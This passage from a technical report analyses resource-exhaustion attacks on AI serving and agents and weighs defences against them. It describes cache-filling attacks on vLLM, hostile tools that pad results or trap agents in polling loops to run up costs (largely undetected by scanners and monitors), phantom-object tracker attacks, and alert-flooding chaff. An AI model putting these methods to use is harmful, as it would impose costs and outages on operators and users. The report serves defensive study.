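Harmless requests also dilute the effect of hostile ones on a server's average cost. *FragToken* (2026) includes a test of an earlier attack that made generation take 2.1 times as long when every request was hostile. When only one request in ten was hostile, generation took just 11% longer. Simple averaging gives the same answer:

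1 + 0.1 × (2.1 − 1) = 1.11

With a stronger attack, such as the 31.5-fold increase that Miao and colleagues measured, one hostile request in ten quadruples the average number of tokens per request. If the work grew in proportion, a server that had been 20% busy would be about 80% busy, and one that had been 50% busy would be overloaded. Continuous batching keeps short requests from waiting behind long ones, but the server still has to generate all the extra tokens.

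Batching absorbs some of that work, because each reading of the model's weights serves many requests. Miao and colleagues sent a vLLM server 20 requests a minute, two of them hostile. The number of requests in progress rose from 2.2 to 17.4, and output slowed from about 80 tokens a second to under 60. The mean time to first token rose from 22.4 to 40.1 milliseconds, an increase too small for users to notice.

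KV cache use rose from 0.1% to 17.3% in the same test. The server could cope because more than four-fifths of its cache was free. If use had kept growing in proportion, about 12 hostile requests a minute would have filled the cache. That is close to the ten a minute in *ThinkTrap*, so the difference between the studies may be smaller than it looks from their headline figures. In both cases, the number of hostile requests matters less than how long each one runs and how much memory it holds.

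### What happens when the cache fills

Continuous batching stops protecting other users once the KV cache is full. By default, vLLM admits requests in order of arrival, which can cause head-of-line blocking. If the first request in line needs more memory than is free, the server admits none, even if those behind it would fit. For example, if the cache has room for 2,000 more tokens, a waiting request with a 6,000-token prompt would hold up any number of 200-token questions.

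When the cache is full, vLLM also evicts the most recently arrived request and puts it back at the front of the queue. To rebuild that request's cache, it processes the prompt again, along with everything the model had already written. In the worst case, this computation grows with the square of the text's length, although modern software reduces it. Another request needing space for a few more tokens can trigger all this work. The evicted request may then block the queue while it waits for enough free memory.

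Ordinary traffic can keep a server overloaded after an attack ends. In simulations reported in *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving*, a backlog formed when a server could have kept up with incoming requests without evictions, but not during a cycle of evictions. Suppose a server can normally complete 100 requests a minute but only 60 while it is evicting. If an attack started the evictions, 70 ordinary requests a minute could then sustain the overload.

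Wang and colleagues used an attack called Fill and Squeeze, which keeps the cache nearly full, to measure how a full cache affects other users. They ran vLLM 0.11.2 with its default settings on one L40S GPU. All customers shared one cache, with no per-customer quotas and no prompt filter. The server admitted requests in order of arrival and evicted the newest requests first. The table compares Fill and Squeeze with three attacks that only try to prolong replies. The times are means for ordinary users, averaged over five runs.

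| Traffic | Qwen3-8B: time to first token | Qwen3-8B: evictions | Gemma3-12B: time to first token | Gemma3-12B: evictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.15 s | 0 | 0.13 s | 0 |
| Engorgio | 0.12 s | 0 | 0.13 s | 0 |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 s | 1,104 | 3.46 s | 3,414 |
| ExtendAttack | 0.85 s | 538 | 10.55 s | 3,179 |
| Fill and Squeeze | 11.05 s | 618 | 97.83 s | 1,367 |

Engorgio caused no evictions and no delay, although it sent far more requests than the other attacks (4,613 to Qwen3-8B, against 180 for Fill and Squeeze). Ordinary users waited longer in every test where the server had to evict requests. LoopLLM was one of the attacks that delayed them, although it raised first-token times by only 3% to 5.7% in the test by Wang and colleagues. Their result therefore holds only while the server has spare memory. Fill and Squeeze caused fewer evictions than LoopLLM but much longer delays,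 mainly by blocking the queue, so the number of evictions does not determine the length of the delay.

The delay was uneven across requests, which the averages don't show. On Qwen3-8B, the slowest 1% of ordinary requests waited about 400 seconds or more. These requests account for over a third of the 11-second average, so most users probably waited much less than that. On Gemma3-12B, the 99th percentile was 168 seconds, less than twice the average, so long waits must have been common.

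This kind of attack can cause long delays even for an operator whose customers ask only short questions. Wang and colleagues tested Fill and Squeeze against a set of brief instructions and a set of longer conversations. On Qwen3-8B, the mean time to first token was 11.05 seconds with the brief instructions and 2.57 seconds with the conversations. Users in the longer conversations got slower output instead.

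Other serving software may be easier to overload. SGLang, an alternative to vLLM, reserves memory for up to 4,096 future tokens each time it admits a request, so it can have no memory left to reserve while physical memory is still free. On SGLang, Engorgio raised Gemma3-12B's mean time to first token to 201 seconds, though it had no effect on vLLM. LoopLLM raised it to 267 seconds, compared with 212 for Fill and Squeeze.

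These were small servers with no limits on individual customers, and a large provider will have more memory and stricter rules. Wang and colleagues did not attack any public service, so their figures cannot predict what would happen to one. An operator can, however, calculate how many long requests its own cache can hold. The 20 GiB cache in the earlier example holds 163,840 tokens, enough for 40 requests of 4,096 tokens but only five of 32,768, the generation limit in the *ThinkTrap* test on Nvidia cards. The calculation should use the memory free at the busiest hour, because ordinary requests will have taken the rest.

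### When a slow component becomes a failed service

Making one part of a service 75 times slower can be disastrous or barely noticeable. Gu and colleagues offer a simple test for a service that carries out its steps one after another. Suppose an attack makes one step A times slower, and that step normally takes up a fraction f of the total time. The end-to-end factor, or how many times slower the whole service becomes, is:

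1 + f(A − 1)

If a website takes 500 milliseconds to check an uploaded photograph and spends 100 of them removing duplicate boxes, f is 0.2. An attack that makes this step ten times slower increases it to 1,000 milliseconds and the whole check to 1,400, or 2.8 times the normal time.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on the deadline. If T is the normal total time and D is the deadline, the service misses the deadline when:

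A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f

If the website allows one second, twice the normal time, the threshold is a sixfold slowdown of the step (1 + 1/0.2 = 6). An attack that slows the step fivefold causes no late checks, but a tenfold slowdown makes every affected check late.

By the same arithmetic, the Fill and Squeeze attack makes a 200-token reply from Qwen3-8B take about 50 seconds, seven times as long as normal. The reply normally takes about 7.1 seconds, including a 0.15-second wait for the first token. The attack increased that wait roughly 75-fold, which alone would have made the whole reply take about 2.5 times as long. It also stretched the average gap between tokens from 35 milliseconds to 194. Those gaps account for 98% of the normal time, so lengthening them added more delay than the longer wait for the first token.

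Most studies of these attacks report only A, so a planner has to find the other numbers. Gu and colleagues list six conditions that determine whether a slow component causes the whole system to fail, including the component's share of the total time. SlowTrack, an attack on the cameras of self-driving cars, made the software that tracks moving objects 454 times slower on average. The whole camera system became only 28 times slower, because tracking normally took a few percent of its time.

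The attack also works only if the output limit lets replies grow long enough to reach the threshold. If ordinary replies are 500 tokens long and the operator's limit is 2,000, no prompt can make a reply more than four times as long as usual, so a service that can tolerate a sixfold increase is safe from that attack. Many operators set the limit much higher than they need. In one survey of 1,455 public translation models, 1,370 allowed 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation uses. When an attack runs all the way to the limit, its published amplification factor depends more on the limit than on the attack.

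When a request reaches a limit, which Gu and colleagues call clipping, it can fail in a different way. A reply that the server cuts off at 2,000 tokens may arrive on time but contain no answer. In tests by Miao and colleagues, the small DeepSeek model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 92.5% to 16.4%. They attribute such drops mainly to replies that ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. Gu and colleagues also describe a chain of several models where the protective limits forced the operator to choose between letting throughput fall to about 1% of normal and discarding 96.7% of the data.

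Some delays outlast the request that caused them and build up. In SlowTrack, false objects stayed in the tracker's memory, so its list of objects grew from about 20 to nearly 1,700 and slowed later frames too. A queue of unfinished requests or a full KV cache slows later requests in a similar way. In these cases, the size of the backlog and the time needed to clear it are more informative than the delay to any single request.

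An attacker's request that takes ten minutes may harm no one or may delay hundreds of other people, depending on whether they share the computing capacity it uses. In one system that Gu and colleagues discuss, a device classifies easy images itself and sends uncertain ones to a larger model in the cloud. An attack called GateDrain made more images look uncertain, which slightly more than doubled the cloud model's work without adding any images. The cloud service was already near capacity, and the 99th-percentile response time for other users became 2.3 to 12.8 times as long, depending on how requests were spaced.

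The effect of a slowdown also depends on how the system handles a late result. In SlowTrack's driving simulations, cars crashed in about 95% of runs. A car that stopped safely whenever its tracker fell behind would have lost automatic driving but avoided many of those crashes. The bank's fixed rules for card payments offer similar protection if they take over whenever the fraud model responds too late.

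## How tool-using agents can be made to run up costs

An AI agent can run up a large bill even when every reply it writes is short. To finish one task, it may call a model dozens of times, and each call usually includes the text of all the earlier steps. If an attacker gets a large document into the first step, the customer pays for that document again at every later step. An attacker can therefore cause this kind of denial of wallet without sending a flood of requests.

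### Why an agent pays for the same text again

Suppose an employee asks an agent to find a report in the company's archive. A program called the host sends the model the request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model returns a tool call, such as a search for the report's title. The host runs the search, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which may return another tool call. The loop ends when the model returns an answer instead. Some providers store the conversation so that the host doesn't have to resend it, but they can still charge for processing it at every model call.

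If the starting prompt has P tokens and each tool result adds T, the first call has P tokens of input, the second has P + T and the Nth has P + (N − 1)T. Over N calls, the total input is:

N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. The formula leaves out the model's replies, which also add to the conversation's length, so the true total is somewhat higher.

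If each call resends the prompt and all earlier results, an agent that starts with a 2,000-token prompt and makes 20 calls, each returning 5,000 tokens, processes 990,000 input tokens. The prompt accounts for 40,000 of these and the results for 950,000 (190 × 5,000). With 500-token results, the total is only 135,000. *Clawdrain* (Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives costs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 that imply a list price of $3 per million input tokens in July 2026. At that rate, the session with long results costs $2.97 and the one with short results about 41 cents. Doubling the number of calls to 40 would raise the cost of the session with long results to $11.94, about four times as much.

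Providers often charge less for text they have recently processed, because they can reuse the KV cache. If repeated text costs a tenth of the normal rate, the 990,000-token session costs about 56 cents, and repeated text still accounts for almost half of that. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reviews research showing that accumulated context makes up most of what agents cost even without an attacker.

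### What a hostile tool can add

*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who control what a tool returns. For example, an attacker might break into an outside document service that a company has connected to its agent. The tool keeps its name and its place on the approved list, but its results now contain padding and encourage the agent to fetch another page. The attacker doesn't need the company's access key or access to its computers.

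The researchers first checked that padding carries over into later calls, using eight sessions of the same three-page search. With 400 tokens of padding in the first result only, each of the three later calls was about 400 tokens longer than in a normal session. With padding in every result, the excess grew from 404 tokens to 812 and then 1,214, as the formula predicts. The excess disappeared when the host removed the padding before the next call. The agent completed the search in all eight sessions, so someone checking only its answers would not have noticed the padding.

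Their main experiment covered 243 normal and attacked sessions on six families of models. The largest amplification, measured as a session's total input divided by the input to its first call, was 14,293-fold. This ratio doesn't compare attacks with normal use, and normal sessions also had high ratios, with medians between 24 and 55 in five of the six families. The ratio also depends heavily on the length of the first prompt. The 990,000-token session above has a ratio of 495, but with a starting prompt of 50 tokens the same 20 calls would have a ratio of 19,020 and cost slightly less.

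At list prices, the most expensive attack session cost $3.40, and the most expensive normal session cost 2.5 cents. The averages were 82 cents and 1.4 cents. At those averages, a service with 1,000 sessions a day would pay $820 a day instead of $14 if an attacker could reach every session. The averages come from 69 attack sessions and only nine normal ones, and the normal sessions used a different task.

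Zhang and colleagues compared attack and normal sessions on the same four-step task. The most expensive attack added only 25% to the cost at one provider and 31% at another. The attack needs many calls to become expensive, and some models stop early. On Llama-3.3-70B, all nine sessions under the simplest attack ended within two turns.

### Keeping, deleting or compressing old results

A host could avoid paying again for old tool results by deleting them, but the agent may need them. Zhang and colleagues tried three policies on 12 tasks at two providers. Keeping every result cost 21% to 36% more than deleting or compressing them. On tasks that depended on earlier results, agents succeeded only 2 times out of 12 at each provider when the host deleted those results. When the host compressed them instead, agents succeeded 10 times at one provider and 11 at the other, about as often as with the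 full history.

A fixed program compressed each result to its main facts, so compression needed no extra model call. The tasks were things like adding up numbers or sorting a list, where a program can easily find the facts that matter. Contracts or error logs would probably be harder to compress this way.

Coding agents can often delete tool output more safely, because they can reopen a file. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) found that hiding old tool results gave the lowest cost in four of five set-ups. But *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* cites a study in which removing 38.4% of tool-output tokens raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent used extra turns to work out what was missing and reread it. Operators trying either method should compare the cost per completed task, since the number of tokens removed can be misleading.

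### Why the published ratios differ

Three other studies report large amplification factors, but each counts something different.

| Study | What the ratio counts | Compared with | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Input tokens over a session | The first call of the same session | 14,293 |
| Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens* | Output tokens per query | Normal runs of the same queries | 658 |
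| Dong and colleagues | Input tokens over a session | A typical ordinary request | 16.4 |
| Yu, Mamo and colleagues (2026), in *OverServe* | Tool calls or API requests | The same task without the attack | 93.9 |

The 990,000-token session has an amplification ratio of 495 by the first measure but 7.3 when compared with the session that had short results. The number of tool calls is not amplified, because both sessions make 20.

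Zhou and colleagues tested an attack in which a hostile tool withholds the real result until the agent has written several long tool calls. On Mistral Large, the average output rose from 87 tokens to 57,255, although the agent usually still finished its task. The attack also filled 35% to 74% of the KV cache, compared with less than 1% in most cases without the attack, and roughly halved the throughput of another job on the same server.

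These tests used a simulated agent, but Dong and colleagues tried a similar attack on OpenClaw, a real open-source assistant that can write and run its own programs. The models often wrote a short script to produce the long text, so typical output never exceeded 5,333 tokens. Costs still rose because the agent kept processing its growing conversation. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a request that normally cost 19 cents cost $1.01 at the most aggressive setting, and the agent didn't return the expected result. Neither figure includes discounts for repeated text.

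Yu and colleagues studied business software sold by flat subscription, where the vendor pays for the agent and the attacker is a customer. The attacker adds a tool that reports whether a background job has finished, then asks the agent to make sure the job is done. If the job never finishes, the agent may keep checking. In the worst case, this raised the number of API requests from 29 to about 2,720. Token use grew much less, by a median of 8.7 times in a separate comparison, or an estimated 1.6 times if the server reuses stored context.

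The tool in that attack gives accurate information, so inspecting it reveals little. Five commercial and open-source scanning methods flagged none of 22 such tools. The monitors that Zhou and colleagues tested flagged their attack less than 3% of the time. A limit on consumption works even if nobody recognises the attack.

### Limits before the next call

Agents also overspend without an attacker. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed budget overruns from public reports about agent software between 2023 and 2026. A single retry loop can cost thousands of dollars before anyone notices. The collection can't show how common such overruns are, because Khan searched for them, but it is a good reason to set limits even if an attack seems unlikely.

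Zhang and colleagues propose four limits, which the host checks before sending a tool result back to the model. The table shows their moderate settings applied to the session with 5,000-token results.

| Limit | Moderate setting | Effect on the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt size | 20,000 tokens per call, 50,000 per session | Blocks the fifth call, which would have 22,000 tokens |
| Context growth | 10,000 tokens since the last call, or more than 2,000 tokens and three times the first prompt | None, since the growth is 5,000 tokens, or 2.5 times the first prompt |
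| Number of calls | Five tool-using turns in a row, three tool calls per turn, 15 in total | Would stop the session at the sixth turn |
| Total spend | 10 cents | Blocks the fifth call, because the first four cost 11 cents |

The session ends after 38,000 tokens instead of 990,000. But the same settings would stop the ordinary session with 500-token results at the sixth turn. Without the limit on turns, the spending limit would stop it after nine calls. In the researchers' tests, the limit on turns interrupted all 60 ordinary workflows of 8 to 12 steps. They then applied that limit only when the context was growing unusually fast. This ended those interruptions, though the 10-cent limit still stopped seven of the workflows.

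The researchers replayed 41 recorded attack sessions against strict, moderate and relaxed versions of the limits, and all three versions stopped every session. A recorded attacker can't change tactics, so the researchers also built seven artificial sessions, most designed to stay under particular limits. With all four limits active, the most expensive of these cost 10.5 cents. It exceeded the 10-cent limit because the host can refuse the next call but can't undo one that has finished.

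The live tests were smaller. In one, the limits stopped 23 of 25 attack sessions before the next model call, and a provider's own size limit had already rejected the other two. In a separate set-up, the limits stopped all ten attack sessions and let all 20 ordinary tasks finish. Those tasks had only four steps, so they are weak evidence of how the limits would affect longer work.

The growth check usually triggered first, with false alarms in 2 of 1,050 ordinary sessions. A ceiling of 20,000 tokens caused no false alarms and also stopped all six types of attack, but it triggered after an average of 4.7 turns instead of 2.3 and let through 26% of the attack instead of 5%. An operator starting with one simple rule could reasonably choose the ceiling.

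Several agents that share a budget can exceed a spending limit that works for one agent. If a dollar is left and two agents check the balance at the same moment, each may start an 80-cent call. Khan reproduced this fault in 30 out of 30 trials. The remedy is to reserve the money before each call and refund what is left over. A lock is also needed so that only one agent can change the balance at a time. A counter with a proper lock prevented overspending in 30 out of 30 trials.

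The reservation has to cover the longest possible reply, so it can set aside far more money than the agent spends. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost. Spending on reasoning models is harder to limit, because providers may charge for hidden reasoning that the output limit doesn't cover. Khan recommends using the provider's controls on reasoning as the main limit for these models.

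Few public tools include any such protection. Zhang and colleagues examined the code of 95 randomly chosen projects that connect tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Only 17 enforced any of the four kinds of limit. One of those limited cost, and none enforced all four. The audit covered only the tools' side of the connection and couldn't detect limits that a company sets when it installs the software. The maintainers of MCP's Python software told the researchers that limiting what goes back to the model is the job of the host, which is the agent application. A customer should therefore check the application's own limits, even if its tools are said to have them.

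### Budgets that retries cannot renew

In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tried to limit spending without losing all the work when a limit is reached. Their host divides each task into a fixed set of subtasks before the agent starts. Each subtask gets one token budget, based on what normal runs needed, and the agent can't get another by retrying or changing its plan. Before every model call, a gateway reserves enough tokens for the whole prompt and the longest permitted reply, and refuses the call if the budget is too small.

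The host checks business records, such as an order database, to decide whether a subtask is complete, and ignores the agent's claim. It then passes a short summary to the next subtask, so old tool results don't build up. If a subtask runs out of budget or gets stuck in a loop, the host may resume it from the last state it can confirm. Each task gets at most three of these recovery attempts, which share a separate pool that holds 10% of the total budget and that the host never refills.

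The researchers tested this system on 127 tasks, mostly in customer service, and compared it with an agent that had the same subtasks but no budgets. Without an attack, each completed 76% of the tasks and used about 180,000 tokens per task. The table shows the results for the strongest version of each of three attacks, all with the model Qwen3.8-Flash.

| Attack | Tokens without budgets | Tokens with budgets | Change in success rate |
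|---|---|---|---|
| Padding added up to four times | 274,700 | 212,800 | Down 14 points, from 57% to 43% |
| One very large tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | Down 3 points |
| Four false error messages | 218,300 | 207,200 | Up 5 points, from 43% to 48% |

The system works best against a single huge result. Against repeated padding, it reduced token use partly by finishing fewer tasks. Dividing the tokens by the success rate gives about 495,000 per completed task with budgets and 482,000 without them, so the defence did not reduce token use by that measure.

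Averaged over all strengths of each attack, the system completed between 55% and 64% of tasks with recovery and between 21% and 31% without it, so an operator who copies only the budgets should expect many more unfinished tasks. The method also needs a known list of subtasks and reliable records to check them against. These exist for a bank's card-replacement procedure but usually not for a programmer's request to find a bug.

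### The dilemma of a spending cap

A spending cap limits the bill, but an attacker can still use up the allowance and stop the customer's work. Zhou and colleagues found that their attack worked on most models even under tight limits on tokens and tool calls, using as much of the allowance as possible.

A cap that is too low does similar damage without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues gave an agent 24 ordinary workflows of ten steps each, with a fixed cap of 10 cents per workflow. The agent finished 13, and the cap interrupted nine others, each after nine steps. Under a second policy, the host raised the cap as it confirmed progress, up to 16 cents, and the agent finished 22. The average cost per workflow rose from 9.9 cents to 11.3, but the cost per finished workflow fell from 18.3 cents to 12.3. The test can't separate the benefit of checking progress from that of a higher cap, so a fixed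 16-cent cap might have done as well.

The cost of normal use varies even when the task is the same. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), the most expensive run of a coding problem generally cost twice as much as the cheapest. A per-session spending cap near the average would interrupt many legitimate runs, so it should be set above the expensive end of normal use. The maximum total cost is the cap multiplied by the number of sessions, which depends on the limits for each account.

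Suppose the bank's chatbot is an agent that handles 500 conversations an hour, which normally cost 5 cents each, or $25 an hour in total. With a cap of 25 cents per conversation, the bill can't rise much above $125 an hour. But if a hostile tool pushes every conversation to the cap before the customer gets an answer, the call centre will receive the same 210 extra calls an hour as in a complete failure. Raising the cap would only let the attacker run up a larger bill, so the bank should disconnect the tool.

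The bank also has to decide what happens to a task that the cap interrupts. An agent might have blocked a customer's lost card but not yet ordered a replacement. If the host has recorded the block, staff can order the new one without starting again.

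## How chaff data swamps detectors and human reviewers

An attacker can use up staff hours as well as tokens, because staff have to finish the task when a spending cap stops an agent halfway through. Chaff data uses up those hours with junk that somebody has to check. The name comes from radar chaff, the bundles of metal-coated strips that British bombers dropped as they approached Hamburg in July 1943. The strips were cut to a length that strongly reflected German radar waves, so operators couldn't pick out the aircraft's echoes from the cloud. Modern radars often can, because they measure how fast an object is moving, and the strips soon slow down in the air.

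Network defenders faced a similar problem in 2001. An intrusion detector compares network traffic with rules that describe known attacks. Two tools, Stick and Snot, sent harmless packets that matched the rules of Snort, a popular open-source detector, so Snort reported attacks that weren't taking place. Snort's developers added an option to ignore packets that didn't belong to an open connection. An attacker could still open real connections, but that took more work and required a genuine network address. Like the radar's speed measurement, this defence checks for something that is hard to fake.

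Chaff can overload the software that processes detections or the people who check the results. The software may miss its deadline within a fraction of a second, while a review team can fall behind for days before a manager notices.

### What 2,000 extra alerts do to a review team

Suppose a company's detector checks 100,000 logins a day for signs of a stolen password. One login in a thousand is malicious, which makes 100 a day. The detector flags 90% of the malicious logins and, by mistake, 1% of the harmless ones:

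Real alerts: 100 × 0.9 = 90

False alerts: 99,900 × 0.01 = 999

The reviewers therefore get 1,089 alerts a day, and only one in twelve is real. At ten minutes each, the alerts take about 182 hours, or a full day's work for 23 people. Suppose the company employs just enough reviewers to check them all.

An attacker then adds 2,000 junk logins that the detector flags. This raises the number of logins by only 2% but almost triples the number of alerts, to 3,089. If the reviewers still check 1,089 alerts, chosen at random, they review 35% of the total and about 32 of the 90 real cases, leaving about 58 unchecked. If the attacker wants to hide one particular login and the detector flags it, its chance of escaping review has risen from zero to about 65%.

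Reviewers who check alerts in order of arrival would eventually get through them all, but too late. After five days of the attack, 10,000 alerts are waiting, and a new one has to wait more than nine days. By then, whoever stole the password has probably finished with the account. The backlog doesn't shrink when the attack stops, because the team could only just keep up with normal work. If overtime raises the team's capacity by 20%, clearing the backlog takes another 46 days.

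These results depend on how convincing the junk is. If reviewers could dismiss each junk login in one minute instead of ten, they would reach about 76 of the 90 real cases.

### Phantom objects in machine vision

Most research on overloading the software concerns the cameras of self-driving cars. A detector draws a box around each object in a video frame, and a tracker links the boxes across frames so that the car can keep track of a pedestrian crossing the road. The tracker compares the new boxes with the objects it is already following, called tracks, so its work grows roughly with the number of boxes times the number of tracks. It also keeps a track for a while after the object disappears, in case a pedestrian has only walked behind a van.

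*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) exploits this memory to fill the tracker with false objects. The attack alters the camera image slightly so that each false object reappears before its track expires. Many detectors limit the number of boxes per frame, but the tracks still accumulate across frames. With 500 boxes per frame and a memory of 30 frames, the tracker could in principle hold about 15,000 tracks.

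The attacker needs detailed knowledge of the detector and a way to alter its images. *SlowPerception* (2024) reports a physical version that uses a projector, with an average delay of 2.5 seconds and 1,918 tracks. SlowTrack's 95% crash rate is uncertain, because Ma and colleagues give that figure in their abstract but 70% in their introduction. Earlier attacks caused crashes in about 30% of runs.

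Some phantom-object attacks also fail when the detector model changes. The survey by Gu and colleagues describes an independent test of four attacks that target an earlier step, where the detector deletes duplicate boxes. None of them worked across different versions or sizes of YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, so an attacker would have to know exactly which model the victim runs.

### A tracker that stays fast but loses sight of the road

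In *TrackShield*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that works inside the tracker. It always limits how many boxes and tracks enter each of the three matching steps. They based the limits on the 99th percentile of normal video, which allowed at most 564 comparisons per frame. When the number of tracks looks abnormal, the defence also limits new tracks, and if the problem persists, it deletes tracks that are young or poorly supported.

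The table shows the results on a small computer of the kind used in vehicles and robots.

| Condition | Average number of tracks | Average tracking time | Frames that took over 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal video, no defence | 20.5 | 3.27 ms | 0% |
| Attack, no defence | 1,677.7 | 139.90 ms | 100% |
| Attack, matching limits only | 489.7 | 12.62 ms | 79.6% |
| Attack, full TrackShield | 1.8 | 6.27 ms | 0.7% |

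The defence, TrackShield, restored the tracker's speed but not its accuracy. In a separate test, the video contained 12,075 correct boxes. The tracker missed 3,860 of them without an attack. During an undefended attack, it missed 8,263 and reported 189,508 false ones. With TrackShield on, it reported only 36 false boxes but missed 12,047 real ones, so a car would get its results on time but with almost every object missing.

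This is partly because TrackShield deletes every new track while the alarm lasts, including those of real objects. When the researchers kept new tracks, thousands of false boxes returned and the tracker still missed more than 95% of the real boxes.

Gu and colleagues argue that a quick but poor result still gives other safety systems a chance to respond. That is true only if those systems can detect that the result is poor. The limits could serve as a warning, because they took effect on every attacked frame but on only 11% of normal ones. A car could slow down or stop when the limits take effect for several frames in a row.

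An alarm that is too sensitive causes similar damage even without an attacker. At the alarm's most sensitive setting, the tracker missed 9,938 boxes on normal video instead of 3,860. At the default setting it missed 4,007, a small increase in exchange for the protection.

### Where to put a limit

A limit protects a processing step only if it reduces the work entering that step. Limiting the step's output is usually too late because the software has already done the work. In a YOLO detector, for example, a final setting limits how many boxes to keep, but it applies after the software has removed duplicates, so it doesn't reduce the work of removing them.

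In the independent test described in Gu and colleagues' survey, lowering this final setting from 300 boxes to 10 reduced the output under attack from 152–300 boxes to 6–8, close to the 5 or so that normal images gave. The test doesn't show that duplicate removal ran any faster, because the software had already compared all the candidates before it discarded the surplus.

Limiting the number of candidates reduces the work of removing duplicates. One version of YOLO passes at most 25,000 candidates to this step, and another passes at most 8,000. If every candidate had to be compared with every other, the higher limit would require about 312 million comparisons and the lower about 32 million. According to the same study's estimates for an ordinary processor, attacks could raise the delay to two seconds in the version with the higher limit, while the delay in the other stayed under half a second.

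Language models are a partial exception, because a limit on output tokens also limits the work of decode, though not of prefill.

Limiting what enters a step also can't recover time already spent in earlier steps. Gu and colleagues tried part of TrackShield on another tracker, which compares the appearance of objects as well as their positions. With this defense, the average time per frame under attack fell from 26.65 seconds to 10.94. Almost all of the remaining time was spent processing appearances, before the limits applied.

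Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackFlood*, placed a limit earlier, between the detector and the tracker. They studied newer detectors that have no separate duplicate-removal step, so phantom boxes can't slow the detector but can still overload the tracker. On one of these, RT-DETR, the attack made the whole system take 1.08 times as long as normal. A limit of 10 boxes per frame reduced this to 1.01 times but let through only 42% of the detections on normal video. A limit of 40 let through 97%, but the system still took 1.07 times as long under attack.

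Neither limit seems worthwhile against that attack, because it caused no missed deadlines in a closely matched test without a limit. Much stronger image changes slowed one combination of detector and tracker 13.5-fold and made it miss every deadline. The researchers didn't test their limit against those changes, or against an attacker who knows the limit and could fill all ten places with phantom objects by giving them higher confidence scores than real ones.

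If the company limits the login alerts it sends to reviewers to 1,089 a day, they can keep up, but the detector still has to process every login. Someone also has to decide which alerts the reviewers will never see.

### The flood of bug reports at curl

The curl project's security reviewers faced one of the best-documented floods of junk reports, though it wasn't a deliberate attack. curl is a free program for transferring data, and its code runs on billions of devices. A team of seven people checks reports of security flaws in it. From April 2019, anyone who reported a real vulnerability could earn a reward. About 15% of the first 477 reports were confirmed.

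That share fell below 5% in 2025. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, blames a surge of worthless AI-written reports and a decline in the quality of the rest. He also suspects some people of acting in bad faith, but has written that many seemed to believe they were helping.

In the first half of 2025, curl received only about two security reports a week. But each report took three or four people 30 minutes to three hours apiece, so a single report could require 1.5 to 12 hours of work. When only one report in twenty is real, the team needs 30 to 240 hours of work for each vulnerability found. At the earlier, higher rate of real reports, it would have been roughly 10 to 80 hours. Some team members had only about three hours a week for curl, and in one week eight reports arrived.

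According to Stenberg, the team could dismiss obvious rubbish in a few minutes, but long, well-argued reports took much more effort to disprove. He also describes a "serious mental toll" on the team. This is one project's account of alert fatigue, the exhaustion from checking too many false alarms. It is good evidence of lost time and morale, but Stenberg didn't measure whether tired reviewers made more mistakes.

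The project tried several remedies before it stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. LWN, a news site about open-source software, reported that asking people to declare their use of AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banning submitters failed because they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped somewhat but not enough.

Ending the rewards didn't reduce the workload. By April, better reports had replaced the junk, and there were more of them (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). In an email that month, Stenberg said reports were arriving at a little over twice the 2025 rate. Losing the reward may have discouraged people from sending junk, but AI tools were also improving, and we can't separate the two effects from curl's experience.

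Many of the new reports were worth reading. In November, Stenberg counted 81 vulnerabilities confirmed so far in 2026, nearly as many as the 87 confirmed in the almost seven years when the project paid rewards. Most of the reports he received in April were written with help from AI. If the team had responded to the junk reports of 2025 by rejecting everything that looked AI-written, it would probably have rejected reports of many real vulnerabilities in 2026.

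### Choosing which alerts people check

The company has time to check only 1,089 of its 3,089 login alerts. The table shows how many of the 90 real cases its reviewers would reach under different review rules. It assumes that they can check a group of similar alerts in ten minutes and that they choose at random when the rule doesn't set the order.

| Rule | What the attacker does | Real cases reached |
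|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Sends any 2,000 junk logins | 32 |
| Group similar alerts | Sends junk of only 20 kinds | 88 |
| Group similar alerts | Makes every junk login different | 32 |
| At most 20 alerts per source | Uses 10 sources | 76 |
| At most 20 alerts per source | Uses 2,000 sources | 32 |
| Highest score first | Sends junk that scores below ordinary alerts | 90 |
| Highest score first | Sends junk that scores above real cases | 0 |
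| 95% by score, 5% at random | Sends junk that scores above real cases | 2 |

Grouping alerts is a sensible first step because it saves a lot of time when the junk is repetitive. But a reviewer who closes a group also closes any real case inside it. An attacker could exploit this by making the junk resemble the one login that matters. The company can reduce this risk by opening a few random alerts from every group and never grouping an administrator's account with ordinary ones.

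Attackers can easily evade a quota for each source by using many fake identities, as curl's reporters did when they replaced their banned accounts. A quota can also hide real cases when innocent people share a source with the attacker. A large office may send all its traffic from one network address, and if junk from that address uses up the quota, nobody will check an alert about a stolen login from the same office. Moving surplus alerts to the back of the queue is safer than deleting them. A single quota for all unknown sources is harder to evade, but it can refuse many more legitimate requests. The survey by Gu and colleagues describes one test in which it raised the share of legitimate requests refused from 2.8% to 52.1%.

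Ranking alerts by score can be the best or the worst way to choose which ones to review, depending on whether the attacker can influence the scores. If an attacker can produce 1,089 junk alerts that score higher than the real cases, the reviewers never reach a real one. Scores that the sender controls are therefore useless. For example, LWN quoted Stenberg's complaint that reporters hoping for a reward label every report "critical". A company could instead rank logins by facts that are harder to fake, such as how much the account can access or whether the sender entered the correct password.

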